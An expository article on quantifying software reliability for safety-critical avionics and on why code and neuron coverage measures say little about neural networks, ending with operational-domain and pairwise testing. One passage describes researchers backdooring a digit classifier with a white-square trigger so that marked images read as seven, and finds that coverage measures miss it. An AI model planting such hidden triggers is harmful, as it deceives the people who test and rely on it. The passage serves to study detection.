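A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second will handle 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To keep the risk of failure during the mission at one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend held, A1 would reach that rate after the removal of 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so that bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the data, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data, for A1 by a factor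 of more than a hundred billion.

Littlewood explains that the waits get so long because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In IBM data he cites, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of use. In tests of a command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

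Littlewood has a more serious objection for safety-critical software, which applies even to modest targets. The last fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier trend contains no information about it. He recommends cautiously treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free time since the fix, so the zero-failure bound applies again.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. A system that gets fewer inputs in service needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same mission target takes about 1.3 years of testing for a system with one input a day and 16 days for one with an input a month. Flight controls get ten or more inputs a second, far too many for this exception to apply. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and somebody has to check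 every answer.

### Even odds of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analyse the problem with Bayesian methods. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed result more likely. They show that, with little prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure.

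A simple way to get this result is to treat all rates as equally plausible at the start. After *t* clean hours, the distribution of *r* has density *t*e^(−*rt*), and the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is

∫ *t*e^(−*rt*) e^(−*rs*) d*r* = *t*/(*t* + *s*),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. This is one half when *s* equals *t*. To have a 99 percent chance of surviving some period, the system must already have run 99 times as long. After 5,000 hours of test flying, the chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would get through its first year, or 3 million hours, without a failure would be about one in 600.

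Real airline software has done far better than that. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with what anyone can know before a system enters service, so this record does not refute them. It does suggest that the prior should reflect more than ignorance, since engineers have reviewed and analysed the software before the test begins. However, it is difficult to quantify how much that work should change the prior.

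### When the required number of tests is practical

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should calculate a failure rate for software where they can, because leaving it out can distort decisions about the rest of the system. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and part C a rate of 10⁻⁵. Analysts sometimes enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹. The software and backup then appear never to fail together, so engineers concentrate on improving C. If the best rate they can justify for the software is 10⁻², the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, and they have been improving the wrong part. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake.

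Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, also shows that some of the testing can be done quickly. His team's test equipment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer could run 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes, enough for 99 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a million. He concedes that for software that runs continuously, the same confidence in less than one failure per million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

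In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper. They agreed that cheap computing had made far more testing feasible, and denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit. They warned that as testing increases, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. An oracle that misses a whole class of failures will miss them in all 4.6 million tests.

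A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) at 99 percent confidence needs about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this kind on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England after the software had received its licence. In his account, the tests used as evidence to judge the software were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. The experts decided that the evidence as a whole supported 10⁻³ but not the original target of 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the plant's safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough.

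### Software that may have no faults

Reviews and static analysis do not measure how often software fails. They give engineers reason to believe that it has no faults at all, or none that could cause a failure of the severity in question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turn this belief into a prediction. If *p* is the probability that the software is fault-free, and *q* is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the probability of *n* flights without failure is

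*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If *p* is 0.99, the software has at least a 99 percent chance of completing any number of flights without failing.

Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo found the value that gives the worst prediction for software that has completed a run without failure. Software with a high *q* would probably have failed during that run, and software with a very low *q* would seldom fail afterwards, so the worst value lies in between. If *p* is 0.9, the chance of completing as many flights again without failure is at least 97 percent, whereas an assessor with little prior knowledge would put it at 50 percent. For ten times as many flights, the chance is still at least 92 percent.

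Flight tests before certification may amount to only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million by 2014. Rushby and colleagues suggest that a certifier initially needs confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole service life. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. This is a plausible account of how aviation gets from a short test programme to a long service life, but it relies on evidence from flights that already carry passengers.

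The weak point in this argument is the value of *p*. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a set of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address, and by checking service records. They described this as future work, so a figure such as 0.99 was an assumption. A single failure would also invalidate the argument, because fault-free software cannot fail. Faults must include wrong requirements, because an assessor who considered only coding errors could have given the 737 MAX's MCAS software a high value of *p*.

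### Pairing a tested channel with a simple one

The probability of perfection is also useful in a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a channel A that is too complex to be perfect and a channel B so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may be. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If they assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, then

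P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

Multiplying A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect is valid, unlike multiplying two failure rates, because whether B is imperfect does not change from one input to the next. In Littlewood's earlier example, A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, which gives a system failure rate of one in a million. Showing A's failure rate at 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, whereas showing the system's rate by testing it directly would take about 4.6 million.

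However, the assessor has only estimates of these two probabilities. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that the estimates may depend on each other even though the events do not. For example, an assessor who misunderstands the plant could be too optimistic about both channels.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can defend a complete prior. An assessor might have good grounds for being 75 percent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, but no idea how to spread the other 25 percent. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the assessor can defend and gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit them.

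Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this to a system that may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75 percent exactly at 10⁻⁵, the highest failure probability that the assessor's belief allows. It puts the other 25 percent just above 10⁻⁴, because a system that is only just unacceptable is the hardest kind to catch by testing. After *n* clean and independent demands, the confidence that the system is acceptable is

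0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This comes to 88 percent after 10,000 demands and reaches 95 percent after about 20,500. Applying the same formula with other priors shows how much the result depends on them.

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ | Clean demands for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Clean demands for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44,900 | 63,300 |
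| 50% | 32,700 | 51,100 |
| 75% | 20,500 | 38,800 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 26,600 |

If an assessor's confidence before testing rises from 50 to 90 percent, the number of failure-free demands needed to reach 95 percent confidence falls by about three-quarters. A company short of time therefore has a strong motive to argue for a higher prior instead of running more tests.

Salako and Zhao also let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. Confidence then rises at first with each clean demand but eventually falls. A system with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would get through a million independent demands without failing only about once in 22,000 attempts, so an assessor who sees a million clean demands should start to suspect the test. Its cases may be too easy, or its oracle may be missing failures. If the assessor thinks the software may be completely fault-free, confidence levels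 off instead of falling. With a 70 percent prior belief that the software is fault-free and a 5 percent prior belief that the tests are positively correlated, confidence can never exceed about 93 percent.

An unjustified prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing that seems necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, started with a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible. With this prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three broad ranges and looked for the worst prior consistent with them. This raised the requirement to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they divided the ranges. Most of the difference came from details of the original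 prior that an assessor might be unable to defend.

A single failure raises the total to 9,229 demands under the original prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 under the worst ones. These totals include the demands before the failure, and the calculation assumes that the repair did not change reliability. This assumption is more cautious than starting again from zero after a fix, as Littlewood recommended in 2000.

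Salako and Muhammad stress that no prior is conservative for every purpose, since the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. They also accept that demonstrating extremely high reliability is often still infeasible because the prior would strongly influence the result. Strigini (2025) told a workshop that a formal argument is valuable because it can show that a claim is outlandish and help identify a more modest one that engineers might be able to support, usually after collecting more evidence.

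### The dispute over IEC 61508's statistical annex

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 lists how many failure-free demands or hours a developer needs for each safety integrity level (SIL) when reusing existing software. For SIL 4, the highest level, it gives 3 billion hours at 95 percent confidence for software that runs continuously. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who has logs of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3 directly from the annex's figures.

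Daniels and Tudor think the whole approach is flawed for most software, because the chance of success changes from one run to the next. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and then fails when the counter returns to zero. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for about 35,000 hours without trouble and fail on the next leap day. They prefer DO-178C, which assigns software no failure rate.

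Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples violate the model's conditions and so cannot show that the model is wrong. An engineer must first define a trial, with a fixed starting state and a definite outcome, and then show that the chance of success is the same in every trial. A program with an old value in its counter does not begin from the same state each time, and a date that never occurred in the test is a new input. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should simply look up a number in the annex.

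Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but the conditions exclude a lot of software. They suit a reactor shutdown device that clears its memory after each use. For an operating system, a trial is the whole run from start-up to shutdown, and Ladkin and Littlewood doubt anyone could show that such long input sequences will occur in future as they did in the past. Linux also leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

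Counting failure-free hours instead of trials can be misleading. In the Boeing 787's generator control units, a software counter would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If airlines had switched every unit off once a week, the fleet could have accumulated any number of failure-free hours without any unit reaching the 248th day.

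## Measuring code and neuron coverage on neural networks

The zero-failure bound applies to a neural network as it does to any other program, because the bound depends only on inputs and results. Structural coverage is harder to apply because it relies on a program doing different jobs in different parts of its code, and a neural network does every job with the same few lines.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The programmer writes only this arithmetic, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

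### Full MC/DC from a single input

Consider a network with one input *x* and two neurons, whose outputs add up to

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

This is the absolute value of *x*. The program is a loop that runs once for each neuron. It calculates the neuron's total, passes it on if it is greater than zero, and otherwise passes on zero.

For *x* = 1, the first neuron's total is 1 and the second's is −1, so this one test runs every line and takes both branches. The decision "greater than zero" has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more, and the test meets the coverage criterion for level A software.

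The coverage tool would have reported 100 percent even if the weights were wrong. Suppose training had produced a network that subtracts the second neuron's output instead of adding it. The network would then compute *x* itself and give the wrong answer for every negative number, but the input 1 would still produce the correct answer, 1. When a programmer types "or" instead of "and" in the spoiler software, the code changes, and MC/DC requires tests that reveal the difference. The wrong weight in the network changes only a stored number and leaves the code the same.

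Real networks behave the same way. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly picked input ran all of a network's code.

### Which DO-178C objectives still work

Dmitriev and colleagues examined the DO-178C objectives for a network whose weights stay fixed after training. They found that the structural coverage objectives can be met, but that meeting them is little evidence of good tests. Other objectives cannot be met because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Developers therefore cannot show that each part of the network has a purpose, or that the tests cover whatever "requirements" the weights express.

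DO-178C has rules for software whose behaviour depends on stored data, such as configuration tables. Developers could try treating a network's weights as such data, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour the weights produce. This is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

They nevertheless argue that a network can meet every objective for level D, where the worst failure is minor. In their scheme, engineers train the network as part of system development and give the finished model to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. The model is a precise list of calculations, so programmers can write code directly from it. The written requirements that guided the training serve as the high-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so the problems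 with traceability and coverage do not arise. Most of the remaining work is familiar, such as testing the program against the high-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs.

This argument about compliance is reasonable, but it succeeds because level D requires less evidence, and it provides no new way to find unintended behaviour. It also depends on engineers being able to write high-level requirements precise enough to test, which may be difficult for a task like recognising a runway. Dmitriev and colleagues left the higher levels for future work.

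### Counting neurons instead of lines

If a programmer had written separate code for each of the two neurons, the test *x* = 1 would have left one branch of each untested. Full branch coverage would have needed a second test, such as *x* = −1. Neuron coverage applies much the same idea to networks of any size by treating each neuron as something the tests should switch on.

Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, it is

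NC = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|,

where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. Pei and colleagues presented it as an estimate of how much of a network's logic the tests had explored.

Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy, and it treats a neuron as either on or off, although a neuron's output can take many values. Lei Ma and colleagues therefore proposed finer measures in *DeepGauge* (2018). Most of these measures use the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data.

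| Measure | What the tests have to do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Reach each of *k* equal sections of every neuron's training range | Sections reached / (*k* × neurons) |
| Boundary coverage | Push every neuron above its training range, and also below it | (Neurons pushed above + neurons pushed below) / (2 × neurons) |
| Strong activation coverage | Push every neuron above its training range | Neurons pushed above / neurons |
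| Top-*k* coverage | Make every neuron one of the *k* most active in its layer | Neurons that were in the top *k* / neurons |

The first measure is for checking the network's main range of operation. Boundary coverage is for checking unusual cases outside that range, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes as an approximation of the network's corner-case behaviour. Top-*k* coverage is based on the idea that the most active neurons in each layer characterise what the network is doing. DeepGauge also counts top-*k* patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons that the tests produce across all the layers.

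*k*-multisection coverage can compare sets of tests but doesn't help in choosing the best single test. A single input gives each neuron one output, which normally falls in one of the *k* sections of its output range. As *DeepGini* (2019) points out, almost every individual test therefore has the same coverage, about 1/*k*.

### A missing limit in the two-neuron network

In the absolute-value network, the tests *x* = 1 and *x* = −1 together switch on both neurons, which gives full neuron coverage. Suppose the intended function is the absolute value but levels off at 5, so an input of 8 should give 5. All the training examples lay between −5 and 5, where the intended function and the plain absolute value agree. The network learned the plain absolute value, so it gives 8 for an input of 8.

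The same two tests achieve full neuron coverage and full top-1 coverage, and neither measure requires a test beyond 5. A tester can also reach full *k*-multisection coverage with inputs between −5 and 5, because the measure covers only the range seen in training. The error resembles omitted code in an ordinary program, because the network has no neuron that limits the output and so none that the tests could leave inactive.

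Strong activation coverage does better here because it requires each neuron to output more than 5, so the tester has to try inputs such as 6 and −6. The network outputs 6 for both, and the tests fail, provided someone knows the answer should be 5. Boundary coverage requires the same two inputs but can never exceed 50 percent on this network, because a ReLU output cannot fall below zero, the bottom of its training range.

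This success depends on the network being so simple. With many neurons, an unfamiliar input can produce a new combination of outputs while each one stays within its usual range. A test suite can then satisfy the criterion without including that input.

### An MC/DC analogue for neurons

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. The researchers treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. They reason that later neurons often represent more complex features of the input, so tests should check both whether a feature appears and how simpler features affect it.

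For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the tester looks for two inputs that produce a certain kind of change in sign or value. A neuron's sign changes if it switches between on and off. Its value changes if its output moves by an amount the tester considers significant.

| Variant | Earlier layer | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Only the chosen neuron switches | Switches |
| Value-sign | The chosen neuron's value changes, but no neuron switches | Switches |
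| Sign-value | Only the chosen neuron switches | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | The chosen neuron's value changes, but no neuron switches | Changes value without switching |

Coverage is the fraction of pairs for which the tests include two suitable inputs. Of the four criteria, sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues added the other three because a network's answer can change a great deal without any neuron switching on or off. They also proved that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches between two tests must have been on in one of them.

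The analogy with MC/DC is weaker than it looks. In one worked example, each of two inputs produces a total for each of the three neurons in a layer, and a neuron in the next layer combines their outputs with weights of 2, −7 and 1.

| Neuron | First input | Second input | Switches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neuron 1 | 0.4 | −1 | Yes |
| Earlier neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | No (zero counts as on) |
| Earlier neuron 3 | −0.1 | −1 | No |
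| Later neuron | 0.8 | −14 | Yes |

The pair of neuron 1 and the later neuron counts as covered because neuron 1 is the only neuron in its layer to switch. But switching neuron 1 off lowers the later neuron's total by only 0.8, to zero, which still counts as on. The fall to −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose output rises from 0 to 2. In real MC/DC, the other conditions stay fixed, so there is only one possible cause. Here the other neurons must keep their signs but can change their values, so the test pair does not isolate the effect of neuron 1.

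Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each at least 97 percent accurate. The tests they generated reached 87 to 100 percent sign-sign coverage. Between 6 and 19 percent of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that its label should stay the same, but which the network labels differently. However, to find good adversarial examples, they also set the test generator to keep the two inputs in each pair as close together as possible, so the results don't show how much the coverage criteria contributed to finding them.

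### Does neuron coverage help to find faults?

DeepXplore runs several networks that do the same job and searches for inputs on which they disagree, much as engineers can do with diverse versions of a program. It also tries to raise neuron coverage. On average, its inputs had 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2 percent higher than adversarial inputs. The tool was therefore good at raising coverage, but these figures don't measure whether higher coverage is useful.

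Zenan Li and colleagues questioned this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Fine-grained criteria divide the possible states of a network into a huge number of regions. They found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search that visits new regions will therefore find plenty of adversarial examples wherever it goes, and this says little about mistakes on ordinary inputs. For natural inputs, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs that the network misclassified, according to Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*

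*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) reports the largest experiment on neuron coverage itself and reaches a harsher conclusion. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. They used two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term, at different strengths, that rewards more varied neuron activity. They then compared each set's neuron coverage with three qualities of a good test set.

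| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with neuron coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the network fail | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two strong positive correlations with finding failures, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same network and attack, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of zero, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. A measure is a poor basis for a certification rule if its relation to failures can reverse when the tester picks another threshold.

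The experiment does not prove that covering more neurons is harmful. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65 percent without the extra term to 35 percent at its highest strength, but some of that fall may come from competition between the attack's two goals. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against using it as the target when generating tests.

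*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended an earlier study by Shenao Yan's team, using four sets of images. It compared a coverage-driven tool, which alters images at random and keeps those that raise coverage, with gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The gradient-based methods found significantly more failures.

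In a more direct test of coverage, Yang and colleagues used only the coverage-driven tool. They retrained some networks on failed tests that had raised coverage and others on failed tests that had not. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on any of 11 measures of quality. The lowest p-value was 0.079, so a modest benefit remains possible, but relying on coverage would require better evidence.

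Yang and colleagues also found a reason to keep coverage-driven tools. Retraining a network to resist gradient-based attacks made it less accurate on the coverage-driven tests, so the two methods expose different weaknesses. This was true even when the coverage-driven tool could only make changes such as adjusting brightness or adding noise. The tools may be useful because of these varied changes rather than the coverage measure, since tests that raised coverage were no better for retraining than tests that did not.

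Pavlitskaya and colleagues found a similar result on a more realistic task, using YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images, on pictures of crowds. They altered images, collected those on which the network did much worse, and retrained it on them. Some versions of the experiment kept only images that also raised coverage. When the alterations were natural ones, such as changes in colour or scale, retraining improved performance on adversarial images by an average of 60 percent with the coverage rule and 63 percent without it. When the alterations were adversarial, the figures were 64 and 67 percent.

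### Test sets with one digit and networks with a backdoor

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that calculates the main measures together. The table shows some of the results for the standard test sets of three networks. LeNet-5 reads handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

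| Measure | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| 10-multisection coverage | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Value-value coverage | 15.2% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

An assessor could call the ResNet20 test set complete or almost worthless, depending on the measure. Stricter criteria also give lower figures for written code, but engineers can examine each gap and eventually explain it. For the network, nobody knows how much of the missing boundary or sign-sign coverage can be reached.

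The researchers next made test sets of 800 digit images, some with all ten digits and others with only one. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was 100 percent for every set, even those with only one digit. Most of the other measures rose as more digits were included.

Their last experiment is the closest to the search for unintended behaviour. They gave a digit-recognition network a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular signal, by adding a small white square to 600 of its 60,000 training images and training it to read any digit with the square as a seven. The finished network was 98.6 percent accurate on ordinary images but only 10.4 percent accurate on images with the square. The backdoor is like the leftover bench-testing routine in the spoiler software, except that the network learned it in training.

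Unlike that routine, the backdoor left no coverage gap, because ordinary images alone gave 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of zero and 100 percent value-value coverage. When the researchers replaced up to a tenth of the test images with ones containing the square, no version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC analogue usefully distinguished the new sets from the original set.

Five measures did rise, including both *k*-multisection versions, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. This is some evidence that finer measures respond to unusual behaviour. However, Usman and colleagues already knew the trigger, a white square, and supplied images containing it. A tester who did not know about the square would have had no such images to add, and low boundary coverage would not have led them to draw a white square on an image.

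### Newer coverage measures

Researchers have continued to propose replacements. One of the most prominent, Neural Coverage or NLC (2023), measures how the outputs of a whole layer vary together instead of treating each neuron separately. It was designed to meet eight requirements for a good criterion and did well in its original experiments.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC does not follow two basic principles of coverage: adding a test should never lower the score, and the order of the tests should not affect it. These principles matter to an assessor because engineers have a reason to leave out a useful test if it can lower the score, and two teams with identical tests can report different figures if the score depends on order. The paper also questions how the original experiments decided which test sets were better. Without a sound ranking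 of test sets, nobody can judge whether a coverage measure ranks them correctly.

Much of the evidence still comes from small image classifiers. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) noted a lack of research on how coverage changes with a network's depth and configuration, and studied this in the LeNet, VGG and ResNet families.

Neuron coverage is harder to apply to language models because many of them use smoother activation functions such as GELU, which turns a total of −1 into about −0.16 instead of zero. These neurons have no natural "off" state, so the threshold is even more arbitrary. Good results on digit classifiers would be weak evidence for using neuron coverage on these models.

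### Why an inactive neuron is not like an uncovered line

Even a measure that reliably predicted failures would leave out the most useful step in structural coverage analysis, in which an engineer reads a line of code that the tests missed and asks which requirement it implements.

About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons stayed inactive throughout 7,386 test images. No requirement mentions any of these neurons, so an engineer cannot look up what they are for. Usman and colleagues suggest that if the tests never activate a neuron, either the network does not need it and developers can remove it, or the tests are inadequate. The measurement does not show which explanation is right. A neuron that stays off in every test image might still be essential on a wet runway at dusk, and removing it would then create a fault.

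The reverse problem is more serious, because unintended behaviour can come from the same neurons as intended behaviour. In the absolute-value network, the first neuron gives the correct answer for an input of 3 and the wrong one for an input of 8, so engineers cannot remove it to fix the error without also losing the correct behaviour. Because a network's intended and unintended functions share the same weights, RTCA's argument that running all the code leaves less room for unintended functions does not hold.

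*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022), a talk on certifying airborne software, also contrasts neural networks with written code, where engineers can tie unintended behaviour to specific lines. In conference slides, Cofer (2023) adds that structural coverage of a network cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data either.

Some researchers have tried to restore the link between coverage and requirements by measuring coverage of network elements that have a meaning. *NPC* (2022), short for Neuron Path Coverage, describes existing criteria as difficult to interpret and measures coverage of paths intended to represent the network's decision logic. Sun and colleagues allow a group of neurons to stand for a feature, and Usman and colleagues plan measures based on patterns of activity that have a recognisable meaning. If engineers knew that a pattern meant "runway marking",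 they could check whether the tests had included a runway marking and which requirement depended on it. They would first need evidence that the pattern has that meaning on every relevant input, which is a claim about the network's behaviour and needs testing itself.

For now, an unusual activation is more useful as information about the input. If an image pushes many neurons beyond the range seen in training, it probably differs from the training data. An engineer can look at the image and check the component's stated conditions of use to determine whether the aircraft might encounter such a scene, even though the neurons can't be traced to any requirement.

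## Testing a learned component across its conditions of use

A component's operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions in which its developers intend it to work. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the ODD might cover the distance to the runway, the height of the sun, the weather and the runway surface. Engineers have no good measure of how much of a network's logic their tests exercise, but they can measure how much of its ODD the tests cover. EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects test data for learned components to cover the whole ODD.

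### Dividing the domain into cells

Engineers first name the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), set a range for each one and divide it into bins, such as five bands of visibility. A cell combines one bin from each parameter, for example "late afternoon, light rain, wet asphalt, two to three kilometres away". They then sort their test data into the cells, list the empty ones, and photograph or simulate new cases to fill them. ODD coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test case.

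In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five variables are the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the two aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the system's previous advice (nine values). Multiplying these numbers gives more than 55 million cells, which the researchers then reduced in two steps.

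| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed and previous advice held fixed | 192,000 |
| Cells judged unable to lead to a collision removed | 76,416 |
| Remaining cells that the test data reached | 2,001 |

The second reduction relies on the aircraft's limited vertical speed. An aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap by at most 53 feet each second. The researchers treat a gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision, so with ten seconds left, only gaps of up to 633 feet can lead to one. They also removed cells in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically.

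The test data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, reached only 2.6 percent of the remaining cells. This is unsurprising, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn each cell into a new simulation.

Stefani and colleagues describe the reduction as conservative and say that it removes no combination relevant to safety, but that depends on their assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at full speed, the limit at ten seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. Two aircraft moving apart are also safe only while they keep moving apart. The network could create a conflict by wrongly telling the lower one to climb, and the reduced set of cells does not require a test of that situation. The coverage figure also would not show whether anyone had tested the network after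 each of the nine kinds of previous advice.

### Covering pairs and triples of values

VerticalCAS has few variables, and a camera-based component would have many more. Dividing each of ten parameters into five bins gives 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) cells. Taking one photograph a minute continuously would fill them in about 18.5 years, if every photograph fell in a new cell.

Combinatorial testing, also called *t*-way testing, only requires the tests to include every combination of values for each set of *t* parameters, rather than every combination for all the parameters together. When *t* = 2, this is called pairwise testing. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them.

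| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
| Every triple | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| Every set of four | 131,250 | 210 | 625 |
| Every full cell | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

Ten parameters require slightly more than the minimum number of tests for pairs, but a few dozen are enough. Engineers can also measure an existing set of images by calculating what share of the pairs or triples it contains.

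The usual justification comes from records of past failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database system. One value, or two in combination, was enough to trigger 70 to 97 percent of the faults, depending on the system, and no fault required a combination of more than six.

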